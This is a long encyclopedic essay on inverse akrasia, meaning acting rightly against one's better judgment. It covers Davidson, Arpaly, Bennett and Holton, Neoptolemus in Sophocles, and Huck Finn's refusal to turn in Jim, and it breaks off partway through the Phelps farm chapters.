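# Inverse akrasia: when sympathy is a better moral guide than reflective judgment

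## Acting against one's better judgment, for worse and for better

Akrasia, a Greek term translated as "weakness of will" or "incontinence", means intentionally doing something other than what one thinks best, all things considered. Philosophers have mostly studied it as a way of going wrong, with stock examples such as eating cake, drinking and being idle. But a person's judgment about what is best can be mistaken, and acting against it may then lead them to do the right thing, which is called inverse akrasia. The best-known example is Huckleberry Finn, the boy in Mark Twain's novel who believes he ought to hand over a runaway slave but cannot bring himself to do it.

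### What akrasia is

A teacher watching television judges that it is time to switch it off and grade essays. Nothing prevents her, but she goes on watching. This example is adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), which contrasts such lapses with choices that are easy to explain. People often pick the more expensive holiday or the less healthy dessert because price and health are only two considerations among many. The teacher, however, has already taken into account everything she thinks relevant, and she still does what she thinks is worse. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates denied that anyone ever does this.

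Most of the modern discussion starts from a definition by the American philosopher Donald Davidson, in *How is Weakness of the Will Possible?* (1970). On this definition, a person acts akratically in doing x if and only if she does x intentionally, believes that some alternative y is open to her, and judges that, all things considered, it would be better to do y than x. She has to hold that judgment while she acts. A dieter who resolves to skip the cake, then tells himself that once a year does no harm and eats it, is not akratic, because he has changed his mind. Akrasia does not require a loss of control. Davidson borrows an example from J. L. Austin, who imagines calmly helping himself to two portions of ice cream at a college dinner, perhaps against his principles.

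Davidson thought such acts certainly occur, but two principles he found nearly self-evident seem to rule them out. The first is that if a person wants to do x more than y, and believes himself free to do either, he will do x if he intentionally does either. The second is that if he judges x better than y, he wants to do x more. Together, they imply that nobody freely and intentionally does what he judges to be worse.

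Davidson's solution was to distinguish judging that y is better "all things considered" from judging outright that y is better. A detective can grant that the evidence so far points to the colonel without concluding that the colonel did it. Similarly, Davidson argued, the akratic person grants that the reasons he has considered favour y but does not conclude outright that y is better. He does not contradict himself, but he is still irrational, because he violates a principle that people should do what they judge best on all the available reasons.

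Many later philosophers find this too narrow. Michael Bratman's character Sam is drinking a bottle of wine the night before an early start. He says outright that it would be best to abstain, but he keeps drinking. Sam seems perfectly possible, and if he is, people can act even against their unqualified conclusions.

Enkrasia, the opposite of akrasia, is acting in line with one's better judgment. Davidson's principle in effect requires enkrasia, and whether that is a good requirement depends a great deal on what the judgment is like.

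### A better judgment need not be a good one

The phrase "better judgment" is misleading because it refers to a person's judgment about which option is better, however good or bad that judgment is. Davidson's definition doesn't require the judgment to be true or to have been reached in any particular way. The person may have worked it out over years or absorbed it from her neighbours without ever examining it.

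A reflective judgment is a verdict that the person has examined and would stand by on reflection. It is not very surprising that sympathy sometimes does better than a prejudice someone inherited and never questioned. The claim that it does better than a reflective judgment is much stronger, and cases that support the weaker claim do not automatically support the stronger one.

In Davidson's favourite example, which does not involve sympathy, a man has just relaxed in bed after a hard day when he remembers that he has not brushed his teeth. He reasons that his teeth are strong and decay is slow at his age, so skipping one night will hardly matter, whereas getting up will spoil his calm and perhaps his sleep. He judges that he would do better to stay in bed. But his feeling that he ought to brush is too strong, and he wearily gets up and does it.

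That is akrasia by the definition, but it reverses the usual picture, since the man's judgment favors comfort and his sense of duty overcomes it. Davidson wanted this reversal because he thought philosophers had confused two ideas, that people act against their judgment and that their baser desires defeat their morals, and he wanted to study the first without the second. The example also shows that the feeling in such a conflict can come from upbringing. The man has thought about his teeth, while his sense of obligation may be little more than what his parents drilled into him. In Huckleberry Finn's case, the judgment comes from his upbringing instead.

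Whether the man did well to get up is a separate question. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, remarks that anyone who thinks people should brush every night will count him as a case of inverse akrasia. Llobera Trias (2017), in *Akrasía inversa genuina de la primera persona*, adds an ending in which the man looks in the mirror and admits that he knew all along he ought to get up and had been making excuses. This ending makes the act look better but weakens the example. If he really knew all along, it is doubtful that he ever sincerely judged it best to stay in bed, and without that judgment he was not akratic.

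### Right by accident, or to one's credit

The term "inverse akrasia" comes from Arpaly and Schroeder's *Praise, Blame and the Whole Self* (1999). They use it for akrasia in which the course a person takes is better than the one their best judgment recommended. Read literally, this definition includes cases where both courses are bad and the person takes the less bad one. In most of the cases philosophers have discussed, however, the act was right and the judgment against it was wrong.

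Holton points out in *Moral Blindsight and Huckleberry Finn* that the definition joins two quite different things. Whether someone is akratic depends on her state of mind, but her akrasia is inverse only if her act was in fact right. So the category includes people who akratically do the right thing out of fear, habitual inattention, or a dull tendency to go along with others, and there is no reason to expect them to have much in common.

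An example from Llobera Trias shows how little it can take for acting against one's better judgment to turn out well. A man decides to go to the gym in the evening but, when the time comes, stays home out of laziness. That night the changing room roof collapses. Staying home was better than going, but his laziness had nothing to do with why.

Another of his characters, a scout leader, is on his way home from fifteen days of camping with twenty children. His uniform is damp and his feet hurt. He drops into a seat on the metro and decides not to give it up to anyone tonight, since there are reserved seats for people who need them. A few stops later, an old woman who has trouble walking gets on, finds no seat and holds the pole. He finds himself standing up and offering her his seat. He still thinks he had good reasons to stay seated, but he is glad he got up.

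Arpaly's account of moral worth, meaning how far a person deserves praise or blame for an act, explains why the two differ. On her view, a person deserves praise for a right act when he does it for the reasons that make it right. Giving up the seat was right because the woman found it hard to stand, and on the natural reading the scout leader gave it up for that reason. If he acted only from a drilled habit of politeness, the case for praising him is weaker.

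Arpaly's contrasting example is Kant's shopkeeper, who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty is good for business. He does the right thing but gets no particular credit for it, and Arpaly notes that this has little to do with how dependable his motive is. Even if the wish for profit always led to fair dealing in some well-arranged market, his honesty would still be a sort of accident, because he would not be acting for any of the reasons that make fair prices fair.

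The more disputed part of her view is that a person can act for the right reasons without recognising them as moral reasons, or even while believing that he is doing wrong. If this were impossible, there could be no praiseworthy inverse akrasia of the kind she finds in Huckleberry Finn. Some philosophers now make praiseworthiness part of the definition. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* reserves "inverse akrasia" for people who deserve praise for doing the right thing for the right reasons against their considered judgment. The wider definition is safer because it leaves open whether a given person deserves praise, which is usually the point in dispute.

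Either version faces a difficulty that Llobera Trias takes over from Manuel Vargas, which is that calling a case inverse already means taking a side on what was right. A slaveholding neighbour who knew everything that went on in Huckleberry Finn's mind would call him akratic but see nothing inverse about it. Taking a side is easy when the issue is slavery, but harder in other cases. To avoid this difficulty, Llobera Trias concentrates on people like the scout leader, who themselves come to think that they did the better thing. This leaves out people who never see that they did well, and a person's second thoughts can be as mistaken as the first.

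### Neoptolemus

Arpaly and Schroeder think the earliest recorded case may be in Sophocles' tragedy *Philoctetes*. On their way to Troy, the Greeks abandoned Philoctetes on the island of Lemnos because they could not stand his screaming or the stench of his foot, which had festered after a snakebite. Years later they learn from a prophecy that they need him and his bow to win the war. Odysseus, whom Philoctetes hates, brings Neoptolemus, the young son of Achilles, to help him get both by lying. Neoptolemus says he would rather fail honestly than win by a trick, but Odysseus persuades him by promising glory, and he agrees to put shame aside for the day.

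The lie works. Philoctetes believes that this friendly young man will take him home, and when an attack of pain comes on, he gives him the bow for safekeeping and falls asleep. He wakes grateful and gets ready to go aboard. Neoptolemus then cannot go on with the deception, and tells him that the ship is bound for Troy.

Aristotle brings up the story twice in Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, first among the puzzles about akrasia. If akrasia means abandoning one's opinion about what to do, whatever that opinion is, then some akrasia will be good, as it was with Neoptolemus. Aristotle also presents a sophist's argument nearby that folly combined with akrasia is virtue, because the fool thinks that good things are bad and his akrasia makes him do the opposite of what he thinks he should, so he does good.

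Aristotle returns to Neoptolemus near the end of the discussion and denies that this was akrasia. Neoptolemus abandoned his resolution for the noble pleasure of telling the truth, and only giving way to a shameful pleasure makes a person akratic. Radoilska (2012), in *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will*, defends this reading of the concept. She argues that for Aristotle, the irrationality of akrasia is inseparable from the blame it deserves, so the concept rules out praiseworthy akrasia.

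The dispute is partly about the meaning of "akrasia". Arpaly herself says that Neoptolemus counts as akratic only in Davidson's sense of the word, not Aristotle's. The sophist's argument still needs an answer, though, and Llobera Trias observes that Aristotle provides the basis for one elsewhere, when he distinguishes doing just acts from being a just person. Folly and akrasia together may lead a fool to do what a virtuous person would have done, but they do not make the fool virtuous.

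Neoptolemus is not clearly akratic, even in Davidson's sense. He goes against what he had resolved to do, but he may only have changed his mind. To be akratic, he must still think, as he speaks, that he ought to keep up the lie.

The play gives some support to each answer. Just before Neoptolemus confesses, he asks aloud what he should do, which suggests he has no settled judgment to go against. Yet after confessing he refuses to return the bow, saying that justice and advantage both require him to obey his commanders, which suggests he still believes in the mission and told the truth in spite of that belief. Later he comes back, says he got the bow shamefully, and returns it despite Odysseus's threats. By then he has clearly changed his mind, so returning the bow is enkrasia. If the play contains inverse akrasia, it is in the confession, and it lasts a few minutes as he moves toward a better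 judgment.

### Four questions

Neoptolemus shows how many different things people may be asking when they ask whether someone did well to follow a feeling. For any such case there are at least these:

- Was the act right?
- Does the person deserve credit for it?
- Was the person rational in doing it?
- How reliable is the kind of feeling that moved them?

Whether an act is right, whether it is rational, and whether the agent earns credit for it are separate questions. Kant's shopkeeper acts rightly and rationally but earns no credit, while the scout leader may earn some even though he acts irrationally by Davidson's standard.

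It is debatable whether Neoptolemus was right to be honest. The prophecy promised Philoctetes a cure at Troy and the Greeks an end to the war, and honesty would have prevented both if Heracles had not appeared at the end of the play and ordered Philoctetes to go. A reader who concludes that Neoptolemus should have kept up the lie can still think well of him for being unable to. Davidson would fault his rationality if he acted against his judgment, but Arpaly, Alison McIntyre and others hold that a judgment can be so poor that a person is more reasonable in going against it. Defenders of the older view reply that someone who ignores her own conclusion has still reasoned badly, however well things turn out.

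Unlike the other questions, the last one can't be answered by a single case. We can grant that pity guided Neoptolemus well on Lemnos, but he felt it for the one man in front of him while an army was out of sight across the water. To learn how often a feeling like that leads people to act rightly, we would have to look at many cases.

That record matters for value extrapolation, the attempt to work out what a person would want under improved conditions, such as more knowledge or longer thought. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have an AI act on what humanity would agree in wanting under such conditions. Any such procedure must handle conflicts between a person's judgments and feelings. If it always corrected the feelings to fit the judgments, the extrapolated Huckleberry Finn would hand over his friend.

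## Huckleberry Finn and the slave hunters

Mark Twain published *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* in 1884 and set it forty or fifty years earlier, when slavery was legal in Missouri. Huck, a boy of thirteen or fourteen, has run away from a violent father. Jim has run away from his owner, Miss Watson, who had also tried to give Huck some schooling and manners. They travel down the Mississippi on a raft, mostly by night, looking for the town of Cairo, where Jim expects to be free. Philosophers have argued for fifty years about what Huck does when he thinks they are close to Cairo.

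### On the raft

The episode is in chapter 16 of Twain's novel, in Project Gutenberg's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn, Part 4* (2004). Jim keeps jumping up at lights that turn out to be fireflies, and he says that being so close to freedom makes him "all over trembly and feverish". Huck starts to tremble too, because he sees for the first time that Jim is nearly free, and he blames himself for it. He tries telling himself that he never took Jim from his owner, Miss Watson. But his conscience, which he describes as a voice that talks back, answers that he knew Jim was running away and could have paddled ashore and told somebody. It adds that Miss Watson never did anything to him except try to teach him. Huck feels so miserable that he almost wishes he were dead.

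Jim, meanwhile, says he will save every cent to buy his wife, who lives on a farm near Miss Watson's, and then the two of them will work to buy their two children. If the children's owner won't sell, he will get an abolitionist to steal them. Huck is appalled, because the children belong to a man he doesn't even know and who has never harmed him. He is sorry to hear Jim say it because it is "such a lowering of him". He tells his conscience to let up, since it is not too late, and resolves to go ashore and tell on Jim as soon as a light shows on the bank. He immediately feels "light as a feather".

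When a light appears, Huck offers to take the canoe and find out whether it is Cairo. Jim gets the canoe ready and lays his old coat in the bottom for Huck to sit on. As Huck pushes off, Jim calls out that he will soon be a free man, that he owes it all to Huck, and that Huck is the best friend he has ever had and the only one he has now. This seems to "take the tuck all out of" Huck, who paddles on slowly, no longer sure whether he is glad he started. When Huck is fifty yards off, Jim calls out that Huck is the only white gentleman who ever kept a promise to him. Huck feels sick but tells himself he has to turn Jim in.

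Two armed men then come along in a skiff, looking for five slaves who escaped that night. They ask whether the man on Huck's raft is white or black. Huck tries to answer but can't get the words out. He decides that he "warn't man enough", gives up trying, and says, "He's white."

The men say they will go and see for themselves. Huck says he wishes they would, because his father is sick on the raft and everyone leaves when Huck asks for help towing it ashore. He is so evasive about the illness that the men conclude it must be smallpox. They back off and advise him to float another twenty miles before looking for help. They feel mean about abandoning him, so each leaves him a twenty-dollar gold piece on a floating board.

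Huck goes back to the raft feeling "bad and low". He is sure he has done wrong, and he thinks it is no use trying to learn to do right when nobody started him off properly as a child. Then he asks himself whether he would feel better if he had given Jim up, and concludes that he would feel just as bad. He can't see the point of doing right when it is troublesome, doing wrong is no trouble, and "the wages is just the same". He decides to stop bothering about it and do whatever comes handiest at the time. Soon afterwards he and Jim find that they had already drifted past Cairo in the fog, so Jim was not as close to freedom as they had believed.

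### The torn letter

The conflict returns in chapter 31, in Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn, Chapters 31 to 35* (2004). Two swindlers who have been travelling on the raft betray Jim for forty dollars, and a farmer named Silas Phelps is holding him for the reward. Huck first thinks of getting word to Miss Watson for Jim's sake, since if Jim has to be a slave, he would be better off near his family. He drops the idea because she might be angry enough to sell Jim down the river, and if she kept him, people would despise Jim for his ingratitude. Huck then thinks about his own reputation, and his shame turns to terror when it strikes him that Providence has been watching him and that Sunday school would have taught him that people who act as he has go to "everlasting fire".

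Huck kneels down to pray but can't, because he knows he doesn't really mean to give up the sin, and "you can't pray a lie." So he writes to Miss Watson to say where Jim is, and again feels as light as a feather, and washed clean of sin for the first time in his life. Instead of praying straight away, he thinks about the trip down the river. He remembers Jim taking Huck's watch on top of his own so that Huck could go on sleeping, how glad Jim was when Huck came back out of the fog, and how Jim called him the only friend he had. He can't think of anything that would harden him against Jim. Then he sees the letter and picks it up, trembling. He says, "All right, then, I'll GO to hell", and tears it up. He then plans how to steal Jim out of slavery again.

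In chapter 16, Huck tries to turn Jim in and fails, within a second or two and in front of men with guns. In chapter 31, nobody is hurrying him, Jim is two miles away, and he chooses not to send the letter. He still thinks that helping Jim is a sin, but it is less clear that he still thinks sending the letter would be better, all things considered, as Davidson's definition of akrasia requires. He may have decided that he would rather be damned. Chapter 16 is therefore the better candidate for inverse akrasia, and it is the chapter that most of the philosophers discuss.

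### All the arguments on one side

The philosophical debate began when Jonathan Bennett, in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974), used chapter 16 to show how sympathy can conflict with a bad morality. Bennett defines a bad morality as a set of principles that someone sincerely accepts but that he and, presumably, his readers deeply disapprove of. Sympathy, as he uses the term, covers any kind of fellow-feeling, such as pity for someone's loneliness or reluctance to do something that will bring him misfortune. It may lead a person to think that he ought to help, but Bennett holds that sympathy itself is only a feeling and contains no such judgment.

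Sympathy can also conflict with a good morality. In Bennett's example, a sick and frightened child clings to its mother and screams when she tries to hand it to the doctor. Sympathy might lead the mother to keep hold of the child, which might well be wrong. Huck thinks he is like a mother who gives way, because he believes he knows the right thing to do and is too weak to do it.

Bennett mainly observes that all the reasons in the chapter favor turning Jim in. Huck knew that Jim was running away, Miss Watson had done Huck no harm, and Jim's children belong to a stranger. Bennett finds no reasons on the other side that someone could state and argue about in the same way. Jim's thanks weaken Huck's resolve, and Jim's remark about the promise makes him feel sick, but Huck never considers what he owes a friend, and Bennett supposes that promises to slaves probably don't count in Huck's morality.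 When the moment comes, Huck doesn't weigh up reasons but simply finds that he can't turn Jim in. Bennett describes what moves him as "unreasoned emotional pulls".

The discussion note *Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975) put the conclusion more bluntly, saying that when sympathy overrides morality, irrationality has overridden reason, even if the result is good. Bennett thinks the result is good in this case, because Huck's principles are narrow and cruel while his sympathies are "broad and kind". But he also thinks Huck draws the wrong lesson by giving up morality altogether. Huck does this because he can't imagine any morality except the one he has picked up from the people around him. It never occurs to him that slavery might be wrong, or that he can't be stealing Jim if nobody can own a person.

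Bennett overstates how one-sided the reasons are. When Huck first found out that Jim had run away, he promised not to tell, and said he would keep his word even though people would call him a low-down abolitionist. Holton points out that Jim is reminding him of this promise when he calls after the canoe. Huck had evidently taken it seriously, so it is at least doubtful that promises to slaves mean nothing to him. In chapter 31, which Bennett doesn't analyse, the memories that stop Huck are mostly of Jim's kindness to him. Anyone defending Huck's choice would cite that kindness as a reason for it, though Huck himself doesn't.

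*Moral Delusion* (1981), another reply to Bennett, prefers the critic Peter Coveney's description of Huck as torn between two moralities, a repressive one and a spontaneous one "of the heart". It also cites a passage early in the novel that fits badly with Bennett's claim that Huck can't or won't think in the abstract. When Miss Watson tells Huck that she is living so as to get into heaven, he sees no advantage in going where she is going and decides not to try for it.

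### What Huck may have noticed about Jim

Arpaly's Huck is no better at moral argument than Bennett's. He believes that people should be loyal to their friends but that property rights outweigh loyalty, and he looks for a loophole but finds none. Arpaly adds an explanation of why Huck is reluctant to turn Jim in.

Huck has spent a long time on the raft with Jim, who talks much as he does, shares his superstitions, and knows and doesn't know the same things. According to Arpaly, Huck is constantly taking in evidence that Jim is a person just like himself. He never stops to think about this evidence, but it leads him to act more and more like Jim's friend. At one point he surprises himself by apologising to Jim, which is unthinkable in a society that regards black men as less than human. Arpaly contrasts him with people who hold liberal opinions but cross the road when they see someone of another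 race, since Huck's opinions are racist but his reactions are much more egalitarian.

On this reading, Huck can't hand Jim over largely because he has come to see Jim as a person. He is acting for an excellent moral reason, although he doesn't know that it is a good reason or that he is acting on it. Arpaly calls him "a good boy with imperfect knowledge".

A person can notice a great deal without realizing it. Arpaly mentions the familiar case of someone who is somehow not surprised when their spouse confesses to cheating.

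Arpaly allows that there could be a different Huck, moved by some primitive mechanism like the one that makes people favour animals with big eyes. He would do the right thing by accident, because he wouldn't be acting for a reason. She thinks this is Bennett's Huck, a squeamish, soft-hearted boy who can't stand to see a man in chains.

That is rather unfair to Bennett. He calls Huck's sympathies "wide and deep", and he defines sympathy for a person in distress as a feeling "for him in his plight". Jim's plight is surely among the things that make it wrong to betray him, so someone who acts out of sympathy for him in that plight is already responding to something relevant. Ordinary compassion is a third possibility, between a reflex triggered by big eyes and a discovery of Jim's humanity that Huck doesn't notice he has made. Bennett and Arpaly disagree more about whether acting from compassion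 counts as acting for a reason than about what was going on inside Huck.

### Why wanting to do right is not enough

Arpaly's verdict on Huck follows from her condition for moral worth, under which to deserve praise for a right act is to have done it for "the reasons making it right". A second clause ties the amount of praise to how deeply the person cares, which matters mainly for comparing Huck with people whose compassion is shallower.

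Arpaly compares Kant's shopkeeper to someone who reads Nabokov's *Lolita* because it is scandalous. The book is excellent, but he chose it for a reason unrelated to its excellence.

Many Kantian philosophers would agree that the grocer earns no credit, but they would say this is because he lacks the motive of duty, the wish to do the right thing because it is right. Barbara Herman, whom Arpaly quotes, holds that an act has moral worth only if the person acts from an interest in its rightness. Arpaly argues that such an interest is neither sufficient nor necessary for moral worth.

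To show that it is not sufficient, she invents an extremist called Ron. After the assassination of the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin, some Jewish extremists said that the murder was horrible mostly because a Jew had killed a Jew. Ron believes that killing people is not generally wrong but that killing a fellow Jew is. He very much wants to kill Tamara, who is Jewish, but refrains because he wants to do the right thing. He is correct that refraining is right, but he believes this only because she is Jewish, which has no bearing on whether he may kill her. He seems to deserve no more credit than the grocer.

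She uses Huck to argue that an interest in doing right is not necessary for praise either. Unlike Ron, who mistakes a morally irrelevant reason for a moral one, Huck acts on a moral reason but thinks he is being weak. If Huck deserves praise, a person can earn it without acting from a wish to do right, since Huck's wish to do right was pushing him the other way.

In *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*, Paulina Sliwa tries to rescue the Kantian view by requiring knowledge as well as good intentions. Her Rightness Condition says that an act has moral worth if and only if the person is moved by a concern to do what is right and by the knowledge that the act is right. This explains why Ron's restraint lacks moral worth. His belief that he shouldn't kill Tamara is true, but it hardly counts as knowledge, because he derived it from a racist principle that happens to give the right answer in her case.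 Huck also fails the condition if he really believes that he is doing wrong. Readers who admire him would then have to be admiring something other than the moral worth of his act, perhaps his kindness.

Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, agrees with Arpaly that right acts have moral worth when people do them for the right reasons, and she thinks this view fits poorly with utilitarianism. If an act is right because it produces the most happiness overall, then someone who helps a friend purely for the friend's sake is not acting for the reason that makes the act right, yet the motive seems perfectly good. Markovits treats this as an objection to utilitarianism, though a committed utilitarian could treat it as an objection to her view. The same problem affects how much credit Huck deserves, because whether he acted for the reasons that made his act right depends on what those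 reasons were. A theory on which Jim's humanity matters only through its effect on total happiness will give Huck less credit than Arpaly does.

*From duty for the right reasons* presents the two positions as rival accounts of the idea that when someone deserves praise for a right act, it is no accident that the act is right. To rule out accident, Arpaly and Markovits require the person's reasons to match the reasons for the act, while Sliwa requires the person to know that the act is right.

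In a more recent paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, Arpaly argues against accepting both views and saying that there are two ways of earning credit. Suppose that acting from a wish to do right earns credit. People with that wish sometimes do wrong because they are honestly mistaken about morality, and it would be strange to blame them for acting on the same motive that earns them credit when they happen to be correct. So honest moral mistakes must excuse people, just as honest factual mistakes do. For example, if Eve gives Sasha poison that she honestly believes is vitamins, she is not to blame for poisoning him.

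But factual mistakes can also take credit away. If Eve gives Sasha vitamins believing they are poison, she deserves no praise for improving his health. If moral mistakes work the same way, then Huck deserves no praise either, because he does the right thing while believing it is wrong. So anyone who wants to praise Huck has to deny that the wish to do right earns credit.

This argument depends mostly on the comparison between factual and moral mistakes, which is open to doubt. Eve thought the pill would kill Sasha, so she can't have given it to him in order to help him. Huck knows what will happen to Jim if he talks, so he can still act for Jim's sake despite his moral mistake. Someone who thinks there are two ways of earning credit could say that Eve's mistake, unlike Huck's, prevents her from acting for the good reason.

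### Can he earn credit without the belief?

In 2012 James Montmarquet criticized both Bennett and Arpaly for what he called anti-intellectualism. He argued that it would have been praiseworthy for Huck to believe he should help Jim, but that Huck lacks this belief and so can't act on it. Perhaps Huck is not to blame for lacking the belief, and therefore not to blame for failing to act on it, but that doesn't mean he deserves praise.

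Montmarquet is right that excusing someone is not the same as giving them credit. But this counts against Huck only if praise for a right act requires the agent to have a moral belief in its favour, which Taylor (2012) denies in *Huck Finn, Moral Reasons and Sympathy*. Taylor argues that many of our everyday moral responses to other people don't depend on any particular moral beliefs about them or their situation, and don't need to. Someone who catches a stumbling stranger has probably not formed the belief that he ought to. Montmarquet could answer that this person doesn't believe he ought to let the stranger fall, whereas Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in. That makes Huck's case stranger, but it is not obvious why it should make his response to Jim worth any less.

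Taylor also disagrees with Arpaly about which comes first, Huck's sense of Jim's humanity or his response to Jim. Arpaly thinks Huck perceives that Jim is a person and that this perception makes Huck reluctant to betray him. Taylor thinks Huck's response in helping Jim determines his sense of Jim's humanity. The novel is compatible with both views. Huck apologizes to Jim before meeting the slave hunters, so he already has some sense of Jim's humanity by then, but the apology is itself a response to Jim, and the sense may have grown out of responses like it. If Taylor is right, it is a little misleading to describe Huck's feeling as a report of something he had already found out, because he found it out by responding to Jim in this way.

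Other philosophers defend Huck's moral credit by attributing better beliefs to him. Fabian Lorentzon (2024), in a *Higher seminar in Practical Philosophy* at Stockholm University, argued that Huck's moral beliefs are partly correct. *Huckleberry Finn and the Motive of Duty Thesis* (2026) makes the stronger claim that Huck acts from duty, because he is implicitly committed to Kant's principle of humanity, which requires people to treat one another as ends and never merely as means.

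The more modest claim is easier to believe, because even Arpaly says that Huck thinks people should stand by their friends. If so, he has a correct moral belief in Jim's favour and goes wrong by letting property rights outweigh it. The 2026 proposal requires Huck to be committed to a principle about everyone, and the novel offers little evidence that he is. What he says and remembers is nearly always about Jim, and he later helps mistreat Jim at the Phelps farm, which is hard to reconcile with respect for humanity as such.

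### Moral blindsight

Textbooks describe patients with blindsight as able to steer around objects while apparently unaware of seeing them. Holton borrows the term and calls what Arpaly finds in Huck "moral blindsight", which means acting for a moral reason, and not merely in accordance with one, while quite unaware of doing so. Holton doubts that Huck has it and suspects that hardly anybody does.

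He begins with Zoë Johnson King's argument that it is impossible. She holds that someone who has no idea she is performing a certain kind of act performs it accidentally. So if Huck has no idea that he is doing the right thing, he does it accidentally, and people earn no credit for what they do by accident.

Holton thinks this proves too much, and he offers riding a bicycle as a counterexample. To turn left, a cyclist first turns the handlebars briefly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean left. Most cyclists don't know they do this, but it is not an accident, because they learned to do it and do it reliably when they need to.

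This leaves moral blindsight possible, but Holton doesn't think Huck is like the cyclist. Countersteering happens too fast to notice, whereas Huck notices that he is protecting Jim and worries about it at length. He also knows that he and Jim trust each other. If he thought all this rested on a moral mistake, his own behaviour ought to baffle him. Self-deception doesn't explain it either, since people who deceive themselves about morality usually do it to look better in their own eyes, and Huck would be doing it to look worse.

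Holton also gives evidence of what Twain intended. In 1895 Twain went on a world tour, giving readings from his books, and the scene with the slave hunters was the most popular. In his notes for introducing it, he described a collision between "a sound heart & a deformed conscience". He also added to the scene itself. After Jim thanks him, Huck now says that he "couldn't seem to tell whether I was doing right or doing wrong". In a version from 1896, Huck returns to the raft and loses his temper with his conscience. He tells it that it would have kept him awake for a week if he had given Jim up, and that it now means to do the same because he hasn't.

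Holton concludes that when Huck lies to the men he has no settled judgment about what is best. If so, he is not acting against his better judgment, and so is not akratic. He is caught between what his upbringing taught him and a feeling that he can half recognise as moral. Holton finds the same mixture in Twain's memory of seeing a man kill a slave with a lump of iron ore. Twain, who was ten, knew that the man had a right to do it, yet it seemed "somehow wrong", though he could not have explained why.

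It is uncertain how much the added lines prove. Twain wrote them more than ten years after the novel, for audiences who knew that slavery was wrong, and he may have been clarifying the original scene or improving it. In the published chapter Huck is unsure whether he is glad he started, which is not quite the same as being unsure whether he is right. After the lie, he says he knew very well he had done wrong. Holton suggests that "wrong" there may mean only what Huck's conscience calls wrong. This is possible, but in chapter 31 Huck expects to go to hell, which would be odd if he only half believed in the rule he was breaking.

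Arpaly and Markovits have both said that their arguments don't depend on reading Twain correctly, because it is enough that a person could act as their Huck does. Holton replies that readers admire Huck after many pages about his life with Jim, so philosophers who change the story can't assume that the admiration will carry over. He also wants to know whether actual people behave like this, since human beings could be made in all sorts of ways. He goes through the other standard examples and concludes that they fail too. Arpaly and Schroeder took Oskar Schindler, as Steven Spielberg's film portrays him, for a self-declared egoist who saved Jews against his own convictions. Holton points to Thomas Keneally's book, the basis for the film, in which Schindler was disgusted by an SS raid on the Jewish quarter of Kraków in December 1939, before he had bought his factory there. In Holton's view,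 Schindler always understood that saving people was morally required.

Arpaly gives a better example in *You Can't Have it Both Ways*. A man called Ted says that perhaps he is not a very moral guy, since he drinks, gambles, sleeps around and doesn't even mind that his brother is gay. He wants people not to be miserable, his friends to be happy, and everyone to live and let live. When his friend Clarissa is having a crisis, he sees that a drink would help her relax and talk, so he buys her one, although he believes drinking is immoral. If that was the right thing to do, Ted did it for the reasons that made it right while believing it was wrong.

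Ted is easy to understand, and most people have probably met someone like him. He knows why he is buying the drink, but he doesn't think of Clarissa's happiness as a moral matter, because he learned that morality is about drink and sex. Some philosophers would say that Ted must therefore mean something else by "morality". Arpaly answers that a slave owner and an abolitionist could argue about whether slavery was wrong and mean the same thing by "wrong", so people can be badly mistaken about morality while still talking about it.

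Holton's point that people want to think well of themselves doesn't rule out a case like Ted's, because Ted has accepted a low opinion of himself without much distress. But Arpaly's Huck is unaware of much more than Ted is. Ted knows what moves him and fails to see that it is a moral reason, while Huck is also supposed to be unaware that he has recognised Jim as a person. Ted's case makes it plausible that people can act for moral reasons without believing they are doing right, but it doesn't support the stronger claim that they can recognise someone as a person without noticing. Ted may not be akratic either. He doesn't care much about morality as he understands it, so he can think that buying the drink is immoral but still the best thing to do.

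### What Huck's reluctance was about

Chapter 31 is evidence that Huck's reluctance to betray Jim is more than squeamishness. Huck has the chance to betray him by letter, with nobody watching and Jim already a prisoner, but he can't do it because he remembers how Jim has treated him. He doesn't picture chains or Jim's face at the moment of capture. If Huck were only squeamish, his reluctance would have no connection with whether he ought to help Jim. He would find it just as hard to hand over a murderer, and he might manage to betray a friend as long as he didn't have to watch.

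If Arpaly is right, Huck's reluctance reflects something he learned about Jim on the raft but never used in reasoning about what he ought to do. Changing his feelings to match his judgment would lose that information. Someone who wanted to improve Huck's judgment would do better to ask him what about Jim made him unable to turn him in. The answer might have given Huck the premise he was missing when he looked for a loophole. On Holton's reading, Huck would need less help, because he already half suspects that his feeling is a guide to what is right.

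Huck's sympathy gives him information mostly about Jim, however. The two slave hunters tell him that five other people have escaped that night, and he doesn't give them a thought. Earlier, when Jim talks of stealing his own children from their owner, Huck is shocked on the owner's behalf and finally decides to report Jim. He has never met the children, and the sympathy that leads him to protect Jim doesn't extend to them.

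## Huckleberry Finn at the Phelps farm

The novel has twelve more chapters after Huck tears up the letter. He sets out to steal Jim from Silas Phelps's farm but spends three weeks helping his friend Tom Sawyer torment Jim as part of a game. Literary scholars call this part "the evasion", Tom's word for an escape with style. Philosophers who write about Huck usually leave it out.

### Tom Sawyer's game

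Phelps's wife is expecting her nephew and mistakes Huck for him. The nephew turns out to be Tom, whom Huck knows from home. Huck meets Tom on the road and tells him that he means to steal Jim out of slavery. Tom starts to say something about Jim, stops to think, and offers to help. He doesn't tell Huck that Miss Watson has died and freed Jim in her will, so Huck is astonished that a boy from a respectable family would stoop to stealing a slave.

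Huck and Tom find Jim in a hut, chained by the leg to a bed. Anyone could free him by lifting the bed and slipping off the chain. Huck suggests stealing the key to the hut at night and leaving on the raft. Tom agrees that this would work but finds it too simple, because the prisoners in his adventure books never get out so easily. Huck thinks Tom's plan will make Jim just as free as his own would, "and maybe get us all killed besides", and he is satisfied with it.

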